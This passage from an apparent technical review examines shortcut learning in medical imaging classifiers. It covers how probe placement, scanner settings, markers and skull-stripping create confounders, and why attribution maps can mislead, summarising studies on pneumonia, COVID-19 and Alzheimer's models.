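An ultrasound operator chooses the plane, the angle and pressure of the probe, the machine settings and the frame to save, so acquisition variables can become correlated with a diagnosis in many ways. The review *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical ultrasound* adds that artifacts such as shadows and reverberations can carry diagnostic information, act as confounders, or do both. B-lines, for example, are diagnostic artifacts.

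**Probe placement.** The position of the probe determines which organs appear in the frame and where. *Deep Learning Techniques for Fatty Liver Using Multi-View Ultrasound Images* lists as a limitation that the location of the liver or kidney varied between images, which may have confounded the models. Sonographers at a clinic might image the liver and kidney together mainly when they suspect a fatty liver, to compare the brightness of the two organs. The kidney would then appear in the same part of the frame in most images with the disease and in few without it. A model could learn to detect the kidney, and its maps for the disease class would agree.

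The fatty liver study used rotated and flipped training images to reduce the effect of the liver's location. In the invented clinic, this would weaken the link between the diagnosis and the kidney's position, but not the link between the diagnosis and whether a kidney is present.

**Machine settings.** Depth settings vary widely. *Evaluating deep learning approaches for AI-assisted lung ultrasound diagnosis* describes a dataset of 1,530 videos from 83 patients, recorded on three scanners at depths from 5 to 30 cm. A pleura 2 cm below the skin would appear 40% of the way down a 5 cm deep image, but only 7% of the way down a 30 cm deep image. On a 7×7 attribution map, the heat would move from the third row to the first.

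A scan setting can therefore increase agreement even if the model doesn't use it as a shortcut. If a clinic scans all its COVID-19 patients at one depth and everyone else at various depths, the COVID-19 patients' maps will agree more closely, although the model may use the pleura in the same way in every patient. Correcting the maps for depth before comparing them would remove this effect.

Gain affects the whole image, but focus sharpens it mainly around a chosen depth. A model that relied on the sharp band would highlight whatever tissue lay there, which is often the tissue the operator wanted to examine. Settings can also affect how visible the disease is. *The Efficacy of Semantics-Preserving Transformations in Self-Supervised Learning for Medical Ultrasound* (VanBerlo, Hoey and colleagues, 2025) describes random changes to depth, brightness, probe type and other features that were meant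 to preserve the clinical content. An expert on the team compared pairs of altered versions of 50 images and thought that only 70% of the pairs gave the same clinical impression. This informal check had only one reader, but it suggests that researchers cannot assume a change in settings leaves the signs of disease unchanged.

Calipers (the marks at either end of a measurement) and on-screen text become part of the data when the operator saves the image. *Whole-examination AI estimation of fetal biometrics from 20-week ultrasound scans* (2024) describes how, in fetal scans, the sonographer usually freezes the video at a suitable view, adds labels and measurements, and saves the frame. Different views require different measurements, so the text and the arrangement of the calipers can each reveal the view.

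**Framing.** Linear probes produce rectangular ultrasound images, and convex probes produce wider, fan-shaped ones. According to *Contrasting EfficientNet, ViT, and gMLP for COVID-19 Detection in Ultrasound Imagery*, linear probes also show the pleural line in finer detail but don't reach as deep, which can make B-lines harder to distinguish. The public collection *COVIDx-US* (2021) contains both types of image. *COVID-Net USPro* left out the linear images because few of the collection's COVID-19 images came from linear probes. If it had kept them, a rectangular outline would have been evidence against COVID-19.

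The angle of the fan also varies with the manufacturer and the depth, and logos and scan parameters often surround the fan. VanBerlo and colleagues blacked out everything outside the fan and cropped each image to the smallest rectangle around it. This removes the logos but keeps the fan's edges. Resizing can add another cue. Suppose one hospital saves images 800 pixels wide and 600 high, and another saves square ones. When software resizes them all to the same square, a round structure from the first hospital becomes a third taller than it is wide, while one from the second stays round.

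A network can detect the border of an image because its filters extend past the image there, and the software usually fills the missing area with zeros. In *Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Segmentation*, Lin, Weng and colleagues (2024) trained a network to outline skin lesions in photographs that mostly showed the lesion in the middle. The network outlined lesions less accurately the farther they were from the centre, because it had learned that skin near the border was usually healthy. A second network, trained on randomly chosen quarters of the photographs, did not have this problem. Batchuluun and colleagues use the term "framing sensitivity" for a related problem in chest X-rays, where both the prediction and the map shift when the area around the lungs changes.

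### Three studies in which maps matched a known disease site

There is a good argument for treating agreement among maps as a sign that a model has found the disease. If the maps highlight the place where doctors expect to find it in patient after patient, even though the training labels never marked that place, coincidence is unlikely. If the model relied on text in a corner, the maps should highlight that corner instead. The argument is strongest when the patients come from several hospitals and the researchers removed obvious shortcuts before training.

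Harmon, Sanford and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial intelligence for the detection of COVID-19 pneumonia on chest CT*, came close to meeting these conditions. Their classifier, developed on scans of 1,280 patients, was 90.8% accurate on 1,337 others. Radiologists had reported that COVID-19 often causes hazy patches near the outer edges of the lungs, and the Grad-CAM maps consistently highlighted those areas in patients with different amounts of disease. Software had already cropped the scans to the lungs, which removed cues such as the isolation bags around patients in Hubei. The team published maps for five patients from four hospitals, one of which had supplied no training data.

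Even so, all five were patients the model had classified correctly. Harmon and colleagues also acknowledge that the positive and negative cases came from separate populations. All but one of the patients with COVID-19 were from China, Italy or Japan, while the controls came from collections in the United States. The model could have used differences in scanners or protocols to tell the two groups apart.

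A further test only partly addresses this. After the team retrained the model without any patients from Tokyo, it still detected COVID-19 in 87 of the 109 patients there. But all 109 had the disease, so a model that labelled every scan from outside the United States as COVID-19 would have done at least as well. The same rule should have worked for 15 patients with COVID-19 at a second hospital in Milan, but the model's accuracy there was only 53–60%, which is some evidence that it was not using that rule.

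Arnold, Baldassano and colleagues (2021), in *Simulated diagnostic performance of low-field MRI*, largely ruled out the hospital as an explanation. They trained a separate model for each disease to distinguish brain scan slices with a lesion from those without. For multiple sclerosis, both types of slice came from the same 20 patients, and therefore the same scanners. The published map for multiple sclerosis highlighted the area around the ventricles, the fluid-filled spaces in the middle of the brain, where lesions are common. They considered this reassuring, but say that such maps are difficult to interpret alone.

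However, the level of the slice could also explain the map. Slices near the top of the head don't contain the ventricles and probably have fewer lesions. A model could do fairly well by recognising slices that pass through the ventricles, and its maps would highlight much the same area. A single published map for the disease can't show whether the model detected lesions or recognised the level of the slice. A better test would compare slices with and without lesions from the same level of the brain.

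*COVID-Net US* (MacLean, Abbasi and colleagues, 2021) reports a lung ultrasound classifier with an AUC of 0.98. Its mapping method marks the regions whose removal or alteration would change the decision most. In all three positive cases shown, it marked the pleural line. A clinician with 15 years of experience reading bedside ultrasound confirmed that these areas contained breaks and other irregularities consistent with COVID-19.

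MacLean and colleagues conclude from the maps that the model uses the relevant part of the image instead of artifacts outside it, and that its decisions are likely to be clinically relevant. They caution that this does not prove the model makes the same decisions as a radiologist. The maps support the first conclusion reasonably well for these three patients. They are weaker evidence for the second, because the appearance of the pleura also depends on the probe and its settings, and the study includes no maps of patients without COVID-19. Maps of other patients scanned with the same probe and settings would show whether the model highlights the pleura only when it is abnormal.

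### Shortcuts in the same place as the disease

In some datasets, the shortcut lies directly on top of the relevant anatomy. In *Removing confounding information from fetal ultrasound images*, Mikolaj, Lin and colleagues (2023) trained networks to recognise views of the fetal head, abdomen and femur. When all the training images contained text and calipers, accuracy was 97.0% on new images with these marks and 85.6% on images without them. Image quality could have caused part of the drop, since clinicians choose their best images to measure. But removing the marks from the training images and filling the gaps with surrounding texture raised accuracy on the same unmarked test images to about 94%, so the marks accounted for at least 8 of the 11 percentage points lost.

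Although the task was to recognise anatomy rather than disease, attribution maps have the same problem here. A map that covered the fetal head could have reflected either the skull or the calipers placed across it. Cropping to the relevant part of the image would not have helped, because the marks are in that part. Removing the marks from the training data left accuracy unchanged, at about 80%, on images from another country that had no marks.

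Lin and colleagues observed the effect on single images by running a model on recordings of sonographers adding text and calipers to a frozen frame. The model's outline of the organ changed even though the tissue in the picture didn't. For the cervix, the outlines before and after the additions had an average overlap score of 82%, where 100% means identical. A model trained on cleaned images scored 97%.

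A model can also use both the disease and the shortcut. Pedersen and colleagues cite earlier work by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues on chest drains as a shortcut for collapsed lung. A model trained on a large public collection of X-rays had an AUC of 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without them. Since 0.770 is well above chance, the model could detect some collapsed lungs without a drain. But its overall AUC overstated how well it worked on untreated patients, who are the ones still waiting for a diagnosis. The drain is usually on the same side of the chest as the collapsed lung, so heat on that side could come from either one, and masking the whole side would remove both.

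Newer models can still have this problem, perhaps to different degrees. When Pedersen and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the features of MedCLIP, which learned from medical images and text, the classifier's AUC was 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without. This gap is much smaller, but some drain labels were wrong. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) notes that modern pretrained image encoders improve overall performance without solving shortcut learning.

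### Lesions and shortcuts without a fixed place

Some diseases have no typical site. A tumour can grow in almost any part of the lung, so even a perfect tumour detector would produce maps that disagree. Framing can hide this variation. Skin lesions can occur anywhere on the body, but photographers aim the camera at them, so they appear near the middle of most photographs. Their maps would then agree mainly because of this framing. The same could happen in ultrasound if operators centre the structure they want to examine.

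Shortcuts don't always have a fixed position either. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025) describes experiments with three artificial ones: a small square in a fixed position, a square in a random position, and faint noise over the whole image. A model that relied on the fixed square would produce maps that agree closely, while the random square would generally make them disagree, like the text marker in a random corner. The effect of the noise is harder to predict because it gives the model evidence everywhere in the image.

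In ultrasound, an attribution map might highlight the disease site even when the classifier relies on a shortcut spread over the whole image. Speckle is the fine grain caused by interference between echoes. Orzeł-Łomozik and colleagues simulated it as noise proportional to each pixel's brightness, a model in which speckle is strongest in bright structures such as the pleural line. If a classifier recognised a scanner by its speckle, its maps could therefore highlight the pleura in every patient although the speckle covers the entire image, and gain can have the same misleading effect.

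Real scanners often differ in more than one way. Pedersen and colleagues found signs in PadChest of a shortcut related to the type of X-ray machine, and thought differences in image noise might explain it. But images from one of the two manufacturers also had a letter "R" in the corner, so they could not tell whether the shortcut was the noise or the letter.

### How much agreement should change the odds

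An invented example shows how weak agreement can be as evidence. Suppose that a researcher considers a shortcut and a disease signal equally likely before seeing any maps, and leaves aside models that use both. Suppose also that maps agree in 80% of models that rely on a shortcut and in 60% of models that detect the disease. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a shortcut after finding agreement is

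P(shortcut | agreement) = (0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5) = 0.57

Out of 100 such models, 40 would rely on a shortcut and have maps that agree, and 30 would detect the disease and have maps that agree. Agreement therefore raises the probability of a shortcut only from 50% to 57% (40 of 70). If the maps disagreed, the probability would fall to 33% (10 of 30).

The place where the maps agree can be much stronger evidence, depending on the dataset. Suppose the maps agree on the known disease site in 55% of models that detect the disease. If the most likely shortcut is text in a corner, this might happen in only 10% of models that rely on a shortcut. Agreement on the disease site would then raise the probability of a disease signal from 50% to 0.55 / (0.55 + 0.10), or 85%. If the most likely shortcut is calipers on the organ itself, the 10% might become 50%, and the probability of a disease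 signal would rise only to 52%. Researchers therefore need to know how the images were made to judge how strong the evidence is.

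## Four studies in which group-level maps pointed to shortcuts

Researchers have found signs of shortcuts in chest X-rays, lung ultrasound and brain MRI by comparing maps or images of many patients. In each case the maps highlighted a region or pattern, but could not show on their own that the diagnostic model relied on an acquisition variable. The X-ray and MRI researchers ran further experiments to test this. The ultrasound researchers asked two doctors to review the maps, but their review answered only part of the question.

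### Where a network finds the hospital in an X-ray

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) tested whether pneumonia models work at hospitals that supplied no training data. They collected 158,323 frontal chest X-rays from three American sources with very different rates of pneumonia.

| Source | X-rays | Patients | Labelled as pneumonia |
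|---|---|---|---|
| NIH Clinical Center | 112,120 | 30,805 | 1.2% |
| Mount Sinai Hospital | 42,396 | 12,904 | 34.2% |
| Indiana University network | 3,807 | 3,683 | 1.0% |

Part of the difference came from the patients. Most of Mount Sinai's X-rays were portable scans of inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, while all of Indiana's showed outpatients. The labels also differed, because the software that labelled Mount Sinai's X-rays counted pneumonia as present even if the radiologist had only mentioned it as a possibility.

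To test how easily a network could identify an X-ray's source, the team trained one to do so. It correctly identified the source of 99.95% of new X-rays from the NIH, 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai and 95.59% of those from Indiana.

They then made class activation maps to see where the evidence for the hospital lay. Each cell of the 7×7 grid had one value, Y, for each hospital, and they converted the three values into a probability:

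P(NIH | cell i,j) = exp(Y_NIH(i,j)) / [exp(Y_NIH(i,j)) + exp(Y_Sinai(i,j)) + exp(Y_Indiana(i,j))]

Finally, they averaged these probabilities over 100 NIH X-rays. A probability means the same thing in every image, so this group-level map avoids the problem caused by rescaling each map to run from 0 to 1.

The averaged map showed evidence for NIH across much of the image, with especially strong evidence in the corners. In a typical X-ray, about 36 of the 49 cells predicted NIH with a probability of at least 95%. Across the 100 images, this count ranged from 21 to 49. A cell in the last layer also responds to parts of the image well outside the block it covers, so some of this spread could come from a few strong features that many cells detect.

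An average cannot show what was in the corners, so Zech and colleagues looked at single X-rays. They subtracted the values for the other two hospitals from the value for NIH, and then subtracted the image's mean, so that only the most influential areas stood out. These maps highlighted a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the field of view to mark the patient's left or right side. But the network didn't need the token, since it could also identify the hospital from most other parts of the image. The team suspected that it was detecting subtle differences in scanning protocol, image processing or file compression, which a radiologist would probably not notice on a heatmap.

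All these maps explain the network that predicts the hospital. They show that the images contained information a network could use to identify the hospital, but they don't show that the pneumonia model, a separate network with its own weights, used the tokens or the corners.

### Whether the pneumonia model used the hospital

The evidence about the pneumonia model came from its performance. The team trained three versions: one on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images, and one on both. The table gives each version's AUC on new images.

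| Training images | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai combined | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The model trained on both hospitals had an AUC of 0.931 on the combined test set, but within each hospital it performed about as well as the model trained only on that hospital's data. The high combined AUC probably reflects the difference in pneumonia rates between the hospitals. Ranking patients only by their hospital's pneumonia rate gave an AUC of 0.861 on the same test set.

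A rough calculation shows why that rule does so well. The AUC compares pairs of patients, one with pneumonia and one without. If the test set had the same pneumonia rates as the full collection, the two patients came from different hospitals in about 75% of pairs, and in nearly 98% of those, the one with pneumonia was from Mount Sinai. A model that recognises the hospital can therefore rank almost all of the pairs from different hospitals correctly without detecting any pneumonia.

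At Indiana, the AUC of the jointly trained model fell from 0.931 to 0.815, mainly because 0.931 overestimated the model's performance. Training on two hospitals does not seem to have made the model worse elsewhere, since it scored higher at Indiana than either single-hospital model. The Indiana figure is uncertain because only 39 X-rays there had pneumonia, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.745 to 0.885.

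To test the explanation directly, Zech and colleagues also drew five groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. They kept the pneumonia rate at 5% in every group but varied how the cases were divided between the hospitals, then trained a new model on each group.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUC on new images from both | AUC at Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
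| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the two training hospitals had equal rates, the models did about as well at Indiana as at those hospitals. As the rates moved apart, the models did better on images from the training hospitals and worse on images from Indiana. The size of the group and the overall rate stayed the same, so this is strong evidence that the models relied on which hospital an image came from when that was predictive of the label. The result doesn't show which feature of the image they used to recognise the hospital.

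Training on a single hospital's images would not necessarily solve the problem. At Mount Sinai, another network correctly identified whether each of 6,254 portable test X-rays came from the wards or the emergency department, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The team inspected the images by hand and found that the departments used machines from different manufacturers. The hospital's archive also stored the emergency images with distinctive text and inverted brightness, so that air looked white. The team had not noticed these differences before, though they are obvious once pointed out. They also say they lacked the patient details needed to identify everything that might distinguish the hospitals.

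### Markers, borders and shoulders in COVID-19 X-rays

In Zech's data, every hospital had patients with and without pneumonia, but many early COVID-19 models were trained on positive X-rays that all came from one source and negative ones that all came from another. Joseph Janizek, who helped lead a study of such models, calls this worst-case confounding in an article by the University of Washington's Allen School (2021).

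DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) built two datasets for *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. Dataset I followed the design used for the published models. Its negative images were the NIH X-rays that Zech's team had also used, and its COVID-19 images came from an online repository of 408 X-rays, most of them cropped from scientific publications. Dataset II, which was meant to be cleaner, combined 96,270 negative X-rays from PadChest, collected at one hospital in Valencia, with 1,596 COVID-19 X-rays from hospitals in the same region. The same research team had published both collections.

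DeGrave and colleagues trained networks on each dataset and tested them on new images from the same dataset and on images from the other. On the other dataset, mean AUC fell from 0.992 to 0.76 for one set of networks and from 0.995 to 0.70 for the second, so the networks lost roughly half of their performance above chance. Keeping both classes within one region did not prevent this drop.

Such a drop could have other causes. A large network might be more prone to learning shortcuts than a small one, but two simpler models generalised no better. The task might also have changed. X-rays chosen for publication probably show clear signs of COVID-19, whereas the Valencia labels came from laboratory tests, so some of those patients may have had normal-looking lungs. DeGrave and colleagues therefore counted a Valencia X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of the disease, but the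 drop remained.

They made their attribution maps with Expected Gradients, a method that compares the patient's X-ray x with reference images x′. Here the references were COVID-19-negative images from the training data. The value of pixel i is

φ_i(x) = average over x′ and α of [ (x_i − x′_i) · ∂f/∂x_i ]

where the method calculates the gradient of the model's output f on a blend of the two images, x′ + α(x − x′), and α is a random number between 0 and 1. A pixel gets a high value if it differs from the references and the output is sensitive to it. The map therefore explains why this patient's score differs from the scores of people without the disease. It has a value for every pixel, so it can pick out a small marker that a 7×7 grid would blur.

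Some maps highlighted the lungs, as they should have, but the maps also frequently highlighted laterality markers, the letters or tokens that indicate the patient's left or right side. Other highlighted features included arrows that appeared only in the online repository, the edges of the image, the outline of the heart and the diaphragm. In one COVID-19 X-ray the two bottom corners were highlighted most strongly, and in another only the diaphragm stood out. Janizek told the Allen School that a model may seem to behave well on a handful of X-rays, and that problems become clear only when researchers look at many.

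For its group-level summary, this study averaged the X-rays rather than the maps. The average images from the four collections had visibly different markers and borders. Averaging doesn't involve a model, so it can show what a network could use as a shortcut, but not whether one does. The maps suggested that these networks did use the differences. In Dataset II, for instance, 58.1% of the COVID-19 images but 4.7% of the negative ones were anterior-posterior views, in which the X-rays pass through the chest from front to back. The view and the patient's position affect how the heart, diaphragm and shoulders appear.

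The researchers also trained a generative network to make COVID-19-negative X-rays look positive and positive ones look negative. The network increased or decreased the opacity of the lungs, which is a real sign of the disease, but it also added or removed markers and changed the brightness of the borders. The classifiers reliably assigned the altered images to the new class, so the changes must have included most of what the classifiers relied on. Because the network made these changes together, the result cannot show how much each one contributed.

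Editing one feature at a time was more informative. DeGrave and colleagues swapped the markers between a COVID-19-positive and a COVID-19-negative X-ray. They also moved the shoulders in another negative image up to the top corners, where they usually appeared in the COVID-19 images. They measured the effect in log odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of COVID-19. For comparison, they made 1,000 similar changes using random patches of the same size. The last column is calculated from their p-values.

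| Edit | Change in log odds | Random changes with a larger effect |
|---|---|---|
| Marker from the positive image placed on the negative one | +13.85 | 4 of 1,000 |
| Marker from the negative image placed on the positive one | −5.63 | 0 of 1,000 |
| Shoulders moved to the top corners of a negative image | +6.57 | 4 of 1,000 |

The effects look less even when converted into probabilities. The first edit raised the predicted probability of COVID-19 from about one in a million to about 50%. The second lowered it only from 99.995% to 98.8%, so the model would still have classified the image as positive. The probability was still below 1% after the third. The edits show that the networks relied on the markers and the position of the shoulders, but that neither feature alone determined the prediction. Each figure comes from a single X-ray, so it doesn't establish how large the effect usually is.

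DeGrave and colleagues argue that even AUCs of 0.70 and 0.76 on the other dataset overstate how well the networks detected the disease itself, because some shortcuts work in both datasets. Networks could identify a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam almost as well at new hospitals, and the difference in positioning between the classes was similar in both datasets. The researchers conclude that only a minority of the performance came from signs of COVID-19. This estimate is plausible but rough, since they could not measure how much of the remaining performance came from shared shortcuts.

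The later study *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* shows how the choice of mapping method can affect this kind of audit. In X-rays from Leeds hospitals that a model had correctly labelled as COVID-19, Grad-CAM consistently highlighted the lower lungs and the edges of the heart. Finer gradient-based maps also picked out monitor wires, breathing tubes and annotations, which a team using only Grad-CAM could easily have missed. The researchers describe these features as possible shortcuts, and the maps alone do not support a firmer claim.

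### Ultrasound maps that peaked above the lung

Born, Wiedemann and colleagues (2020), in *Accelerating COVID-19 Differential Diagnosis with Explainable Ultrasound Image Analysis*, produced the peak-density plots for lung ultrasound mentioned earlier. They compiled a public dataset of 106 videos and 33 still images from medical websites, publications and companies, and from healthy volunteers on their team. For their experiments, they used only the recordings from convex probes, which gave 693 frames of COVID-19, 377 of bacterial pneumonia and 295 of healthy lungs.

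They cropped every image to a square that left out text, measurement bars and artifacts at the borders, which removed the most obvious shortcuts. They then split the data into five parts and trained the model five times, each time testing it on the part they had left out. All frames of a video stayed in the same part, but the dataset contains little information about the patients, so two videos of one person could have ended up in different parts.

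Born and colleagues' main model, a network with average pooling and one layer of weights, classified 90% of the frames correctly. It recognised 93% of the COVID-19 frames but also labelled about 22% of the healthy frames as COVID-19. For each image, the team marked the hottest point of the class activation map. The points were widely scattered, but those for bacterial pneumonia tended to lie in the centre and lower part of the frame, while those for COVID-19 and healthy lungs tended to lie higher up. The team considered the higher points a problem because the upper part of a lung ultrasound image usually shows only skin and muscle.

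To test whether the classes differed, they calculated the maximum mean discrepancy, which measures the distance between the distributions of two sets of points and is 0 when the distributions are identical.

| Classes compared | Maximum mean discrepancy |
|---|---|
| COVID-19 and bacterial pneumonia | 0.0051 |
| COVID-19 and healthy | 0.0061 |
| Bacterial pneumonia and healthy | 0.0065 |

All three differences were statistically significant, though the significance may be overstated if the test treated every frame as an independent sample. The peaks for COVID-19 and healthy lungs were both high in the frame, but by this measure they were further apart than the peaks for COVID-19 and pneumonia. Each map also shows evidence for a different class, so comparing the maps does not show whether the model finds the same kind of evidence in different places.

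### Muscle or pleura?

The peaks near the top of the image could have a more favourable explanation. Many signs of COVID-19 occur at or just below the pleural line, the lower boundary of the chest wall. At a large depth setting, a coarse heatmap cell in that region could cover both pleura and muscle, so a peak that seemed to lie in muscle might come from the pleura.

The peak plots are not enough to settle this because they show height in the frame, not distance from the pleura. Born and colleagues flipped some training images upside down, so height alone would have been an unreliable cue. The model probably responded to the appearance of something near the probe, which could have been the pleura or the chest wall.

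The expert review helps a little. Two doctors experienced in ultrasound independently looked at 50 videos that the model had classified correctly. Each video had two maps, one from networks trained on it and one from networks that were not, and the doctors did not know which was which. They scored how useful each map was from −3 (only distracting) to 3 (very helpful). Maps from networks not trained on the video averaged 2.05 for bacterial pneumonia, 0 for healthy lungs and −0.25 for COVID-19. The doctors also noted which patterns were visible and which ones the maps highlighted.

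| Pattern | Videos where it was visible | Highlighted, according to expert 1 | Highlighted, according to expert 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consolidated lung tissue | 18 | 17 | 17 |
| A-lines (horizontal echoes typical of healthy lungs) | 13 | 6 | 10 |
| B-lines | 12 | 0 | 6 |
| Pleural line | 20 | Not mentioned | 9 |

Both experts found that the maps for bacterial pneumonia usually highlighted consolidated tissue, its characteristic sign. They disagreed completely about B-lines, the main sign of COVID-19 in the dataset. The second expert thought the maps highlighted the pleural line in 9 of the 20 videos where it was visible, which gives the favourable explanation some support. However, in 13 of the 50 videos the maps highlighted mostly fat, muscle or skin, so the pleura cannot explain all the high peaks. This count combines all the diagnoses, so it does not show how often this happened in COVID-19.

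Heat on muscle in the attribution maps may point to a shortcut, but it doesn't show what the shortcut is. One possibility is the source of the videos. Some of the healthy recordings came from the researchers' own volunteers, whose chest walls may look different from those of hospital patients, and the operators who scanned them may have used different settings. Nobody masked the tissue above the pleura to see whether the predictions changed, so it remains unclear whether the model relied on that tissue.

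Born and colleagues did test the model on other recordings. It correctly labelled 77.5% of 40 COVID-19 videos from an Italian project and about 92% of 26 healthy videos. The result is hard to interpret because the COVID-19 and healthy videos again came from different sources. The Italian videos also had no individual labels. The two experts reviewed the nine that the model got wrong and saw no signs of disease in six, so some of these may not have been errors.

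### Heat at the edge of the brain after skull-stripping

Software can add a misleading feature to a scan after it is taken. Many studies of brain MRI use skull-stripping, in which a program removes everything outside the brain. This leaves the brain with a sharp artificial edge against a black background, although it seems a sensible precaution against shortcuts because Alzheimer's disease affects the brain and not the skull. Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues (2025) investigated how this edge affects what networks learn in *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification*.

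The study used 990 scans of 159 people with Alzheimer's disease and 990 scans of 201 healthy people of similar age and sex, all from ADNI, a large American collection. The researchers aligned each scan to a standard brain and made eight versions of it, four with the skull and four without. In each set of four, one version kept the normal grey levels and the other three were black and white, showing everything brighter than a threshold in white. The low threshold left little more than an outline, while the higher ones also revealed the ventricles and, at the highest, the hippocampus, a structure that shrinks early in Alzheimer's disease.

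For each version, they trained the same small three-dimensional network up to 30 times, with different data splits and starting weights. They kept all scans of a person in the same part of the split. The table shows average accuracy on new ADNI scans and on 759 scans from Austria not used in training.

| Version of the scan | With skull, ADNI | With skull, Austria | Skull-stripped, ADNI | Skull-stripped, Austria |
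|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey levels | 71.1% | 72.3% | 81.6% | 72.9% |
| Black and white, low threshold | about 62.5% | 52.5% | 78.1% | 58.5% |
| Black and white, middle threshold | 72.7% | 51.9% | 79.6% | 52.2% |
| Black and white, high threshold | 78.0% | 69.5% | 81.6% | about 68% |

On the ADNI scans, skull-stripping raised accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. Removing the grey levels afterwards lowered accuracy little or not at all, so a network could do almost as well from shapes as from the full image. The low-threshold versions contain hardly any detail inside the brain, and skull-stripping mainly added the brain's outline to them, yet it raised accuracy by about 16 points.

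The outline is therefore enough for good accuracy, but the network trained on grey images may not have used it, since two networks can be equally accurate for different reasons. The maps provide evidence about what the networks used. Tinauer and colleagues applied layer-wise relevance propagation to the test scans, using the best training run for each version, and averaged the heatmaps. In the skull-stripped versions, the mean heatmaps were hottest along the edge of the brain, whether or not the scans had grey levels.

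They also compared each network's maps with those of the network trained on skull-stripped grey images. The correlation was 0.51 to 0.58 for the black-and-white skull-stripped versions and only 0.08 to 0.23 for the versions that included the skull. Part of this contrast could come from the large black background that skull-stripped scans share, since empty background raises correlations. The top 10% of relevance overlapped only modestly even among the skull-stripped versions, with an intersection over union of 0.15 to 0.17, compared with at most 0.01 for the versions that included the skull.

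The mean heatmaps and the accuracies together are good evidence that skull-stripping changed which image features the networks used. It is less clear whether the brain's outline counts as a shortcut. Alzheimer's disease shrinks the brain, so the brain's size and shape are real evidence of the disease, and doctors use brain volume in diagnosis. Tinauer and colleagues call the outline a shortcut because the preprocessing artificially emphasises the brain's edge, and because the networks seem to make little use of changes within the tissue that might be more specific to the disease.

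The Austrian scans strengthen their argument. On these scans, the network trained on skull-stripped grey images was only 0.6 percentage points more accurate than the one trained on images with the skull, so almost all the benefit of skull-stripping had disappeared. The team had prepared both collections in the same way, but after skull-stripping, the Austrian brains differed systematically in volume from those in ADNI, which they suggest may explain the loss. If so, the networks had learned a relationship between volume and diagnosis that depended partly on how the software separated the brain from the skull in a particular collection.

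The team also did not match patients and controls by scanning site. In the pool from which it selected its ADNI scans, one site had supplied 80 scans, all of healthy people, and another had supplied 40, all of patients. A network could therefore have gained some accuracy by recognising the site, even though the two groups had the same average age and a similar balance of men and women.

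## When the map misreports what the model uses

An attribution map can highlight a region that the model does not use, or leave out one that it does. If a mapping method makes the same mistake in every image, the maps within a class will look alike whether or not the images have a disease or a shortcut in common. To find out how maps go wrong, researchers have scrambled the weights of trained networks, built networks that cannot use part of an image, planted shortcuts in training data, and compared maps with radiologists' outlines.

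### How a mapping method can create agreement

Coarse grids and smoothing hide differences in position. On a 7×7 grid, two small lesions 20 pixels apart may fall within the same 32-pixel cell and produce the same map. Suppose two maps are each a row of ten cells with one hot cell near the middle, and the hot cells are adjacent. The maps correlate at −0.11. If smoothing replaces every cell with the average of itself and its two neighbours, the correlation rises to 0.52.

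Grad-CAM can also highlight parts of the image that have no effect on the score, because it gives each channel a single weight for the whole image. Suppose a channel has a value of 2 in the upper half of an image and 6 in the lower half, and the network multiplies the upper value by 1 and the lower value by 0. The score is 2, all from the upper half. The gradients are 1 and 0, which Grad-CAM averages to 0.5. The map is therefore 0.5 × 2 = 1 in the upper half and 0.5 × 6 = 3 in the lower half, even though the lower half has no effect on the score.

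In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) tested Grad-CAM on a version of VGG16, a standard photograph classifier. They permanently set some of its weights to zero so that the bottom 54 rows of pixels, 24% of the image, could not affect the output. The network still had the correct label among its top five guesses 87.0% of the time, but Grad-CAM highlighted objects in those rows. They also proved that, for a simpler, untrained network with more than 20 filters, the expected heat is above zero wherever the image is not completely black.

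A related method, HiResCAM, multiplies each cell by its own gradient and would give the correct values of 2 and 0 in the example above. Grad-CAM also avoids this error in networks that end in average pooling and one layer of weights, because all the cells in a channel then have the same gradient. In other networks, a channel that responds to bright lines could make Grad-CAM highlight the pleura in every lung ultrasound image, even if the later layers did not use that part of the image.

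Many methods are also sensitive to edges. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, explained why, using a network with a single 3×3 filter w. The network slides the filter over the image, sets negative results to zero and adds up the rest. The gradient of this total, l, with respect to the pixel in row i and column j is

∂l/∂x_i,j = Σ_k Σ_m a_i+k,j+m · w_k,m

where k and m run from −1 to 1, and a is 1 where the filter gave a positive result and 0 elsewhere. In an evenly grey area, all nine values of a are the same, so every pixel has the same gradient. At an edge some are 1 and others 0, which changes the gradient and makes the edge visible in the map. This happens even if the filter's weights are random.

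The same formula may explain why attribution can be stronger near the centre. A pixel in the corner lies under only four of the nine filter positions, so its gradient has fewer terms and tends to be smaller. The zeros that software adds around the image can have the opposite effect, because they create an artificial edge along the border of any picture that doesn't fade to black. Either effect would make maps from different patients look more alike. Comparing the class's maps with those of healthy patients should reveal such a pattern if it appears in every image.

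### Scrambling the weights or the labels

A map that explains what a network has learned should change when the network loses what it learned. Adebayo and colleagues turned this idea into two checks. The first scrambles the weights:

1. Make a map of an image with the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the last layer with random numbers and make the map again.
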